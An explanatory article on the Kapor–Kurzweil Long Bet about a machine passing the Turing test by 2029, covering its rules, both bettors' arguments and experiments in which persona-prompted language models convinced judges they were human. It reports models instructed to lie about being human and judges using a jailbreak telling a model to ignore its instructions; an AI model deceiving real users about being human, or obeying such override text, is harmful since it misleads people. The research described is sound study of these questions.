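# The Kapor–Kurzweil Long Bet on a machine passing the Turing test by 2029

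## The bet of 2002 and the rules that decide it

In April 2002, the American technology entrepreneurs Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil each bet $10,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. In the test, people exchange typed messages with a machine, which passes if they cannot tell it from a human being. Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus Development, bet that no computer would pass in time. Kurzweil, an author and artificial intelligence pioneer, bet that one would. If Kapor wins, the full $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

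The wager is the first entry on Long Bets, a public register of long-term predictions. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) states the proposition in Kapor's negative form: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor doubted that a machine with no body and no human experience could pass as human under questioning, while Kurzweil expected exponential progress in computing and brain science to produce one that could. The detailed terms clarify that "by 2029" means by the end of that year. *Wanna Bet?* (Harmon, 2002) listed it as the biggest bet on the site at the time. It remained the biggest until Warren Buffett bet $1 million against a hedge fund operator, according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet* by the site's co-founder Kevin Kelly (2008).

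Who wins depends almost entirely on what it means to pass, and Turing's own description settles less of that than one might expect.

### The game Turing described

The test is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with one based on a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them written questions to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, and Turing supposed that her best plan was probably to tell the truth. His new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. People today generally picture a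 machine and a human of either sex, with the interrogator trying to pick out the machine.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, treats the easily forgotten game between the man and the woman as part of the scoring, with interrogators' error rate in that game as the standard for the machine. Most people instead remember Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers of one well-known contest mistook this forecast for a pass mark, and add that Turing never set a length for the game.

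According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing did not specify a number of trials either, though decent evidence for a figure like 70 per cent would require a fairly large number. The historian of computing Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds no number of interrogators in Turing's paper and counts four different pairings of players, one of them between two machines. He concludes that Turing was conducting a thought experiment and had no fixed protocol in mind. Turing himself changed the format in the 1952 BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, replacing the lone interrogator with a jury whose members would judge many times and would sometimes be dealing with a real man. To pass, the machine would have to fool a "considerable proportion" of them.

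So anyone who wants to stake money on the Turing test has to finish designing it first.

### How Long Bets holds the money

Kelly and Stewart Brand founded Long Bets in 2002 to make people answerable for their predictions. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs Long Bets. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) introduced the first wagers to readers of Wired magazine. At the time, the minimum stake was $1,000 and the minimum term was two years. Both sides must publish an argument so that readers can later compare the reasoning with what happened.

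The stakes are legally donations. Under the general rules of Long Bets, each bettor pays at the start and may deduct the payment from tax immediately. The money goes into a long-term investment portfolio called the Farsight Fund. Kelly says the charitable arrangement is a way around the laws against wagering. The foundation takes half of the fund's growth to pay for the service, and the other half accumulates for the winning charity. For example, if the investments grew by 6 per cent every year, the $20,000 would grow by 3 per cent a year and reach about $44,000 after 27 years. The foundation cannot legally guarantee that the winner's chosen charity will get the money, but its reputation depends on paying out as promised.

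Odds are always even, and there are no partial wins. If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, that settles the bet; otherwise the Long Now Foundation decides. Either man could therefore concede, and the bet would end without anyone running the elaborate test they designed.

### The procedure

Kurzweil prepared the detailed terms in consultation with Kapor and published them on 9 April 2002 as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In them the two men describe Turing as "very specifically nonspecific" about how to run his test, and give the length of the interrogation and the sophistication of the judge and foils as examples. (A foil is a real person whom the judges interview alongside the machine.)

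The rules first define who and what may take part. A Human is a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, either inside the body, such as a neural implant, or outside it, such as an external computer. A person genetically enhanced beyond the human level of 2001 does not qualify either. Everyone involved in the test except the machine, including the organisers, must be a Human in this sense. A Computer is any nonbiological intelligence, including both hardware and software, built with any technology. It must not contain biological neurons, but it may emulate them.

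A three-member Turing Test Committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or designate someone to fill it, and these two members choose the third. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent the views in his essay. If the two members cannot agree on a third, the foundation picks someone to hold a "middle ground" position. The committee selects the judges and foils, specifies the equipment, and writes the instructions for everyone involved. Its main duty is to prevent cheating, and where the general rules don't cover something, it should follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can.

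In each trial, three judges each interview four candidates: one computer and three human foils whom the judges do not know personally or by reputation. Each interview lasts two hours, whereas Turing's forecast concerned five minutes of questioning. The judge and candidate exchange text messages, as in an instant-messaging chat of 2001. Each judge therefore spends eight hours interviewing, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A session, or one organised staging of the test, contains at least three trials and so at least 72 hours of interviews.

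The foils and the computer should all respond in as human a way as possible, and none of them has to tell the truth. The computer more or less has to lie, since honest answers about its past would reveal that it is a machine. Turing would have had no objection. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, quotes a 1952 remark in which he permitted the machine "all sorts of tricks" to appear more human. Letting the foils invent their pasts is a bigger departure from Turing's game, in which the human contestant tries to help the interrogator. A foil who makes up a life story could easily confuse a judge who is looking for inconsistencies, which probably helps the machine a little.

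Kurzweil, his designee, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session before 2029, and whoever calls it selects or provides the one computer that will compete. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls the session, that person must also supply or raise the money for it. The foundation may decline to conduct more than two early sessions if it finds further ones too great a burden. A final session follows in 2029. Kurzweil wins if any computer passes before the deadline, so his side loses only the money spent on a failed early session.

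### Two conditions for a pass

After the interviews, each judge declares each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer must pass two tests. It passes the Human Determination Test if at least two of the three judges declare it human. It passes the Rank Order Test if its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two foils. A candidate's median rank is the middle value of the three ranks the judges give it. The table shows two invented trials, with the three judges' ranks in the same order throughout.

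| Candidate | Ranks, trial A | Median | Ranks, trial B | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Foil 1 | 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2, 4, 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |

In trial A, the computer passes the Rank Order Test because its median rank of 3 beats those of two foils, even though all three judges ranked at least one foil as more human.

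Trial B is odder because the computer passes the Human Determination Test but fails the trial. Suppose the first judge thinks all four candidates are human but ranks the computer as the least convincing, the second mistakes Foil 3 for the machine, and the third correctly identifies the computer. Two of the three judges have called the computer human, which is enough to pass the Human Determination Test. But the first and third judges gave it the lowest rank, so its median rank is 1. That leaves only one rank of 1 among the foils, and a foil needs two to have a median of 1. Every foil's median would therefore be higher than the computer's, even with different foils.

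If each judge uses each rank once, the computer's median rank largely determines whether it passes the Rank Order Test. With a median of 3 or 4 it always passes, because two foils would need medians of 4 to stop it and only three 4s are available. With a median of 1 it always fails. With a median of 2 it usually fails, and passes only if one foil gets a 3 or 4 from every judge and the other two foils do poorly.

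Trial B also depends on a judge being free to call all four candidates human. The rules don't prevent this, since the verdicts are separate, but the committee writes the judges' instructions and could tell them that exactly one candidate is a machine and that they must name it. A consistent judge would then name the candidate they ranked last. If a computer passed the Rank Order Test, at least two judges must have ranked it above last place, so it would also pass the Human Determination Test, making that test redundant.

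### What the rules leave open

The most serious gap in the rules is that Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials in a session but gave no formula for combining the results. The most literal reading is that one successful trial is enough, since they define a pass by the votes of three judges, which describes a single trial. But the computer might instead have to pass a majority of the trials, or all of them. If a computer has an even chance in each trial and the trials are independent, it passes at least one of three with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and all three with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Early sessions would further raise the chance of at least one pass. Two of them and the final one would make nine trials, and the probability would rise to about 0.998.

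An even chance is less arbitrary than it looks, because even a perfect mimic of a human would fail at least 44 per cent of trials. If the judges could only guess, each would be equally likely to rank the mimic 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 64 equally likely combinations across three judges. In 32 of these its median rank is 3 or 4 and it passes the Rank Order Test. In ten its median is 1 and it fails. In the other 22 its median is 2 and the result depends on the foils' ranks, which on average adds the equivalent of four more passes. The total is 36 out of 64, or about 56 per cent. A computer can do better only by seeming *more* human than the foils. If it had to pass all three trials, the perfect mimic would succeed at most 18 per cent of the time. That seems a good reason to reject the strictest reading, though letting one lucky trial win the bet has obvious problems too.

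The trials may also not be independent, because it is unclear whether the committee must find new judges and foils for each one. If the same three judges served in all three trials, each would interview for 24 hours in total and would begin the second trial having already spent two hours with each candidate.

The terms of the bet do not require the judges to have any expertise, although Kapor, in his essay on the register, imagines "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil assumes a competent one in his argument (he has since pressed for sophisticated judges). For guidance, the terms direct the committee to Turing's 1950 paper, where the interrogator is "average". In 1952 Turing added that the judges should not be expert about machines. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing had two reasons. He believed that people who can explain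 and predict a machine's behaviour are little inclined to see intelligence in it, and he wanted a pass to mark a change in how the general public regarded machines. When Temtsin and colleagues staged the game, they followed Turing and excluded anyone from their university's computer science and philosophy departments. The committee could defend doing the same or appointing three specialists in exposing chatbots, and the choice might well decide the result.

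The definition of a Human has become harder to apply. In 2002, readers probably took the clause about external computers to mean augmented people of the future. Now that AI use is common, a literal reader could apply it to much of the population, including most of the people suited to the committee. A narrower rule, that nobody may consult a machine during the test, could at least be enforced by supervising the room. But the wording doesn't easily support that reading, because the clause describes a kind of person rather than conduct during the interviews.

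The rules do not define cheating, although the committee exists to prevent it. They allow fictional histories, so they presumably also allow instructing a machine to play a particular character. Gonçalves takes a much stricter view of what Turing wanted, arguing that a machine engineered specifically to pass should not qualify. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing described arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result as a "gross form of cheating". This is hard to reconcile completely with the "tricks" that Turing allowed a year later, and a committee instructed to follow Turing could find support for either position.

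The rules also have practical gaps. The clause that makes the caller pay for a session exempts the final one in 2029 without assigning the cost to anyone else. It is also unclear who would choose the computer for that session, which matters a good deal because only one may compete.

Kurzweil and Kapor may change the general rules by agreement, and the committee may change them if either man is unavailable, but only if a rule is inconsistent with another, conflicts with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine, is unfair, or is infeasible to carry out. The definition of a Human could probably be revised as infeasible. The missing formula for combining trials fits these grounds less clearly, because a gap is not exactly an inconsistency, and while both men are available either can refuse any change. The committee might avoid the problem by treating the formula as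 one of the "other details" that it has authority to supply. The third member would then probably decide, since the other two would be the bettors or their delegates.

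## Why each man expected to win, and how the arguments have fared

When Kapor and Kurzweil published the rules in April 2002, each also published an essay explaining why he expected to win, and Kurzweil added a reply to Kapor's. Both thought the test was very hard and that a machine would have to know a great deal about human life to pass it. They disagreed about whether a machine could acquire that knowledge by 2029.

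### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argues that people are conscious, have bodies with which they constantly perceive and act on their surroundings, and have feelings that shape what they can think. A computer has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, so he concludes that it cannot have human experiences. People talk all the time about how things look, smell and feel, and a judge who wants to expose the machine can ask it about such experiences.

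That would not be enough to win the bet, because the judges see only text, and a machine that has never smelled bread could still write about it like someone who has. Kapor therefore also has to show that a machine couldn't learn to write this way, and for this he relies on tacit knowledge. He argues that people learn mainly from experience, with book learning as "a layer on top of that". They have never written down most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional life, and often could not explain how they know it. In his view, a computer that reads a whole library will still lack this knowledge. It might become a kind of savant, but he expects a judge to spot it easily.

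Knowledge that nobody can put into words is no use to the judge, because a human foil can't type it either. Kapor's argument therefore depends on knowledge that people rarely write down but can express when asked.

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since he thought both depended on storing and recalling facts. (IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011.) He thought it far less likely that a machine could combine ideas in new ways or match the full range of human imagination.

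### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil predicted the 2029 date before he made the bet. In a March 2025 speech, transcribed in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled predicting in 1999, from data on the price of computing, that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. By his account, Stanford held a conference about the prediction in 2000, where about 80 per cent of the several hundred experts agreed that machines would reach that level but thought it would take a hundred years.

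In his essay for the bet, Kurzweil predicts three stages: computers become as powerful as the brain, researchers copy the brain's methods into software, and the resulting machine educates itself by reading all of human literature.

For the first stage, he estimated the brain's capacity by treating each connection between neurons as a simple calculator:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 operations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

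All three factors are rough, but because computing power grows exponentially, even a tenfold error would shift the forecast by only a few years. Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, says the power of information technologies doubles every year. At that rate, if the brain were ten times as powerful as he thought, computers would need only another 3.3 years to catch up. Growth may have been slower. In his 2025 speech, he said computation per dollar had increased 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which works out at one doubling about every 18 months. A tenfold error would then delay the forecast by five years. His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* makes the forecast easier to meet by lowering his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ operations per second, 200 times fewer than in the essay.

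Kurzweil was less careful about progress in general. In his reply to Kapor, he says that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the current rate. He seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade (20 + 40 + 80 = 140). If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 101 years. That is still a lot of progress, but neither figure measures how much is needed for a machine to pass a Turing test.

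The second stage was always the weak point. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and looked to reverse engineering of the brain for the software. Researchers would scan the brain in finer detail, work out how each region processes information, and build machines that use the same methods. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his reasons for expecting this in time in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and he believed that working models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so the software could easily have come late. Doubling the data about the brain also doesn't necessarily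 double our understanding of it.

Kurzweil also held that a machine would need fully human-level intelligence to pass a properly designed Turing test, and that no set of tricks, or method simpler than those behind human intelligence, would be enough. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts Hayes and Ford's 1995 objection that when a machine passes, we can't tell whether it is intelligent or the interrogator was not clever enough to ask informative questions. Kurzweil could answer that a test with such an interrogator was badly designed. But if the only evidence of bad design is that a trick worked, his claim is true by definition and is not a prediction. To avoid that, somebody has to decide what counts as a good test before the machine takes it, which is more or less the job he and Kapor gave to their committee.

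### Kurzweil's replies to Kapor

Kapor had a low opinion of the reverse-engineering plan, which he saw as the latest episode in a long history of over-optimism. He blamed that over-optimism on the field's extremists, not on most of its researchers. In the 1950s, programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems encouraged computer scientists to dream of intelligent machines, but mostly failures followed. In the 1980s, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Many of the companies collapsed when the systems proved useful only in narrow domains.

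Kurzweil agreed about expert systems but thought Kapor was criticising the wrong technology. He saw pattern recognition as the core strength of human intelligence and following logical rules as secondary. He expected future machines to be "massively parallel" and self-organising, like the brain. He added that Kapor had overlooked the hundreds of places where narrow-purpose AI was already in use.

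Kapor also doubted that the brain is a computer. He wrote that nobody knew whether information processing was enough to account for what people do when they are conscious, and that Kurzweil had merely assumed that it was. Hormones, for example, regulate emotion, and emotion regulates thought. He expected the computer metaphor to fall out of use like earlier ones such as "the heart as pump" and "the brain as telephone switchboard", although the first is a weak example because the heart is a pump. Kurzweil replied that the hormonal system is far simpler than the nervous system and carries much less information. He granted that the brain works partly by analogue methods, but said that engineers could imitate these digitally or build analogue machines.

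Kurzweil's answers on bodies, emotion and consciousness are brief. He wrote that machines will have bodies too, in both real and virtual reality. He agreed that responding appropriately to emotion is the most complex thing people do, and made it the main target of the reverse engineering. On consciousness, he distinguished whether a machine is really aware from whether it can behave like a self-aware being, for instance by modelling itself and its relations with others. He held that only the behaviour matters in a Turing test, which seems right for the bet because no judge has to decide whether a candidate is conscious.

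Kurzweil said Kapor's most compelling argument was that most experience is not book learning, and he granted the point. He answered that AI systems with bodies would learn by dealing directly with people and by watching huge amounts of human interaction over the web. If machines had needed bodies before they could hold a convincing conversation, his timetable would have depended on robotics as well as brain science.

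Kurzweil himself pointed out that the computer has to invent a human past, which the rules allow, and that people find it harder to defend a fictional history than a real one. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, and wrote that this was what he was betting on. That conclusion goes further than his argument supports. A machine that must lie consistently for two hours needs to be better than most people at one skill, which some novelists and con artists have without being superhuman. The skill also suits current systems fairly well, because a language model can process the entire conversation again before each answer and is less likely to forget the details it has invented.

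### The machines that came instead

Neither man foresaw large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which have renewed interest in the bet. Developers did not need to scan a brain to build them. A model learns mostly by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on an amount that would take a person 20,000 years to read, according to an estimate cited by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Developers then refine the model by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the responses that people prefer.

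Kurzweil was therefore wrong about the main route, but some of his other expectations were closer. These models are parallel pattern recognisers that organise themselves during training, much more like what he described than like an expert system. He was also partly right about hardware. In a talk transcribed by Coconote, he explains that language models existed earlier but "didn't work very well" until computing became cheap enough. His three stages happened out of order. He expected engineers to build a brain-like intelligence and then have it read, but in practice the reading produced most of the intelligence.

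Kapor's doubts about the brain as a computer were good reasons to distrust Kurzweil's plan, but developers have taken a different route, so those doubts now do little to support the case against a machine passing. His argument about tacit knowledge, which researchers can now test, applies more directly to today's machines than to the ones Kurzweil imagined, because language models learn mainly from text.

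### Can text carry tacit knowledge?

French (2000) had earlier made a similar argument in *Peeking behind the screen*, which claimed that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had lived a human life in something very like a human body. He proposed asking what he called subcognitive questions, which people answer from a lifetime of associations without quite knowing how. Examples include how nice a wet bath towel smells, from 1 to 10, and how good the name Flugly is for a glamorous actress or for a teddy bear. The interrogator would first put a long list of such questions to a sample of people. She would then put the same list to both candidates and pick as human the one whose answers were statistically closer to the sample's. French admitted that many intelligent people would also fail this test, such as those from other cultures.

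Seven months before the bet, Turney replied with a very simple program in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001). It sent queries to the search engine AltaVista, which indexed about 350 million English web pages, and counted how often words appeared near each other. To rate Flugly as a name for a teddy bear, for example, it calculated the share of pages containing both "teddy" and "bear" in which a capitalised word beginning with "Flu" stood within ten words of "bear". The share was 421 out of 508,833 for the teddy bear, 4 out of 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. The program scaled these shares to ratings from 1 to 10, giving the teddy bear 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1, the order French had suggested. It also rated freshly baked bread 10 for smell and the ocean 7.

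This is a weak imitation of a person. The one page about an actress concerned a milk advertising campaign and matched because of the word "Fluid". The wet bath towel got a 5 by default because AltaVista found only three relevant pages, none of them helpful. Turney checked the answers only with an informal survey. But he had found the gap in the tacit-knowledge argument before Kapor published it. Kapor assumed that what people never state explicitly "will not be found in books", which doesn't follow. Perhaps nobody has written down how well Flugly suits a teddy bear as a name, but the writing of millions of people can still contain the answer, spread across sentences about other things.

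Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by four language models. Some scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it through the senses, such as smell, or through movement, such as with their hands. At first the models' responses repeatedly included the objection that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

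| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, the models did worst where knowledge depends most on the body, as Kapor would have predicted. Xu and colleagues offer one explanation that Kapor also gave, that people describe their movements less often, so a model has less text to learn from. But every success on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, the strongest of the four models. It had trained on images as well as text, and it improved on its text-only predecessor most on scales connected with vision. Kapor's claim about books may therefore still hold to some extent, but that doesn't help him much with the bet, which lets the computer learn from anything. These ratings also date from 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

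The direct evidence on emotion goes against Kapor. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five multiple-choice tests around the start of 2025. A typical question is what Alfonso is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace (relief). The models averaged 81 per cent, while the people in the original studies had averaged 56 per cent. The questions were available online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Choosing the right word from a list is also much easier than talking about one's own grief to a suspicious stranger. Still, the models could hardly have scored this well if people's writing had taught them nothing about feelings.

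The best recent evidence for Kapor comes from open-ended questions. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked each model for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They then classified the answers as sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, or merely verbal. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer that involved emotions or inner states. The researchers also measured whether models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The best model scored 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the scores were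 0.33 and 0.91, and larger models did not do reliably better.

The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.89, and on this task larger models did better. So the models seem to have picked up much of the knowledge that Kapor thought text could not carry, but without a direct prompt they don't use it as people do.

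A smart judge might therefore learn more by asking what comes to mind at the word "justice" than by asking how a wet towel smells. How well this would work in the bet is uncertain. The 0.97 figure compares the pooled answers of groups, and a single foil giving four answers per word would agree with the group far less closely. The researchers also gave the models the original instructions for human participants, whereas the computer in the bet must pass as a particular person. Two hours per candidate is enough for a long list of words, and unless the committee forbids it, a judge could collect human answers beforehand, as French proposed. But psychologists have already published such answers, and the computer's developers could train it on them.

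## Claims that a machine has passed, from 2014 to 2026

On 7 June 2014, twelve years into the bet, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. The next day, the university announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. That month, people around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet.

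### Eugene Goostman

Thirty judges took part. One of them, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes five five-minute sessions, each a simultaneous chat with a human and a chatbot, which left about two and a half minutes for each. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), a program would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* reported that Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges and beat four other chatbots. That is ten judges, and nine would not have been enough to pass.

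The computer scientist Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”* that the organisers had wrongly treated Turing's 70 per cent forecast as a pass mark. The blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) adds that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance, whereas these judges had identified Goostman correctly almost 70 per cent of the time.

Goostman's developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its poor English, ignorance and abrupt changes of subject to the boy's age and nationality.

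Kurzweil's foundation stood to receive the stakes, but he rejected the claim two days after the announcement, in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014). He argued that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes, and that posing as a child with English as a second language effectively restricted the conversation. He had also tried the chatbot, which repeated itself word for word and lost track of what he had told it. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he had two and added two more, it replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number.

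Kurzweil had expected premature announcements. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that people would define the test differently, so there would be a period of claims that a machine had passed, and that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk the early ones. He thought that by the time there was broad agreement, a machine would long since have passed. Only some of his objections to Goostman follow from the rules of the bet, which require two-hour interviews but don't stop a computer from posing as a child who speaks poor English.

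### The San Diego experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen produced much stronger evidence in experiments at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* and published an extended version in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026.

For the original experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge chatted for up to five minutes with two candidates on a split screen, a machine and a fellow participant, then had to say which was the human. Everyone played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human candidate. The median chat had eight messages.

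The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included to check whether the judges could spot a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen gave the language models a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human and facts that real participants would know, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt after testing five prompts and seven models.

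The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. It includes a later experiment with 15-minute games.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online judges, 5 minutes | Online judges, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
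| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | not tested |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

Across both groups in the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time with the persona and 36 per cent without it. LLaMa won 56 per cent with the persona and 38 per cent without it, while GPT-4o won 21 per cent and ELIZA 23 per cent. Among the online judges, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 27 per cent, close enough to the threshold used at Reading in 2014 to show how low that threshold was.

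Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did not pick it as the human significantly less than half the time. This is far more demanding than the 30 per cent threshold, but the fewer games researchers run, the harder it is to show that a machine falls short. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona met the criterion among the online judges, who picked it 42 per cent of the time. It failed with the undergraduates, who could ask about campus life and student slang. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on having too few games to show a shortfall, because both groups picked it significantly more than half the time.

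The persona raises the same question as Goostman's. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, thought Goostman's character strongly resembled the slang-using young person in an earlier prompt by Jones and Bergen, and suspected that the prompt explained that earlier pass. Jones and Bergen reply that any AI system needs instructions of some kind. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. It is not clear that this follows, since a judge who decides on writing style alone could prefer the machine just for using more slang.

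### What the judges asked and relied on

The judges mostly made small talk, asking about such things as the candidates' day or job in 61 per cent of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent), and many went by gut feeling.

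Kapor had expected a judge to expose the machine by asking about human experience. In San Diego this was among the least effective approaches, along with asking about the weather. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate such answers because their training text contains so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all previous ones. Few judges tried either, so it's hard to know whether the methods worked or whether better judges happened to use them.

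Judges also tended to be right when they picked a candidate as the human for not knowing something that any AI should know. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Judges compare each candidate with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI, and a machine can fit the first better than an actual person does, which helps to explain how a machine could beat real people at seeming human. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), however, argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a perfect imitation should win half the time, so judges who do worse than chance suggest a badly run experiment. They also object that nobody earned a bonus for a correct verdict, that switching between the two roles could confuse participants, and that judges were right only 76 per cent of the time even against ELIZA.

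The point about bonuses seems fair, but the one about perfect imitation is less convincing. Real people differ in how human they seem in a chat, and some would win more than half their games against other people. Jones and Bergen add that their human candidates might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. In any case, beating people helps a computer in the bet, because it does better on the Rank Order Test if it seems more human than the foils.

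### Longer games

The published paper's main change from the first version was a 15-minute experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. They also stopped judges from ending games early. The median chat grew to 22 messages, and both language models passed again.

GPT-5's lower score can't show the effect of longer games, because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. In the longer games, LLaMa scored nine percentage points lower than in the five-minute online games, and ELIZA scored eleven points lower. These differences could be due to chance. Within the longer games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

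GPT-4-Turbo failed when Temtsin and colleagues staged Turing's game with no time limit. Of 37 judges, 36 identified it, after an average of about 14 minutes. For comparison, the researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of 37 judges were right in that game, although they took 24 minutes on average.

Temtsin and colleagues found that the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. The model and its instructions probably mattered more than the extra time. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt asked for a strange combination of formal language and frequent grammatical errors, nearly the opposite of the San Diego persona. GPT-4o had also done badly in San Diego when it had no persona, even though its games lasted only five minutes. Rahimov and colleagues describe a similar failure in an experiment by Ricardo Restrepo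 Echavarría, whose judges caught ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten sessions of about seven minutes.

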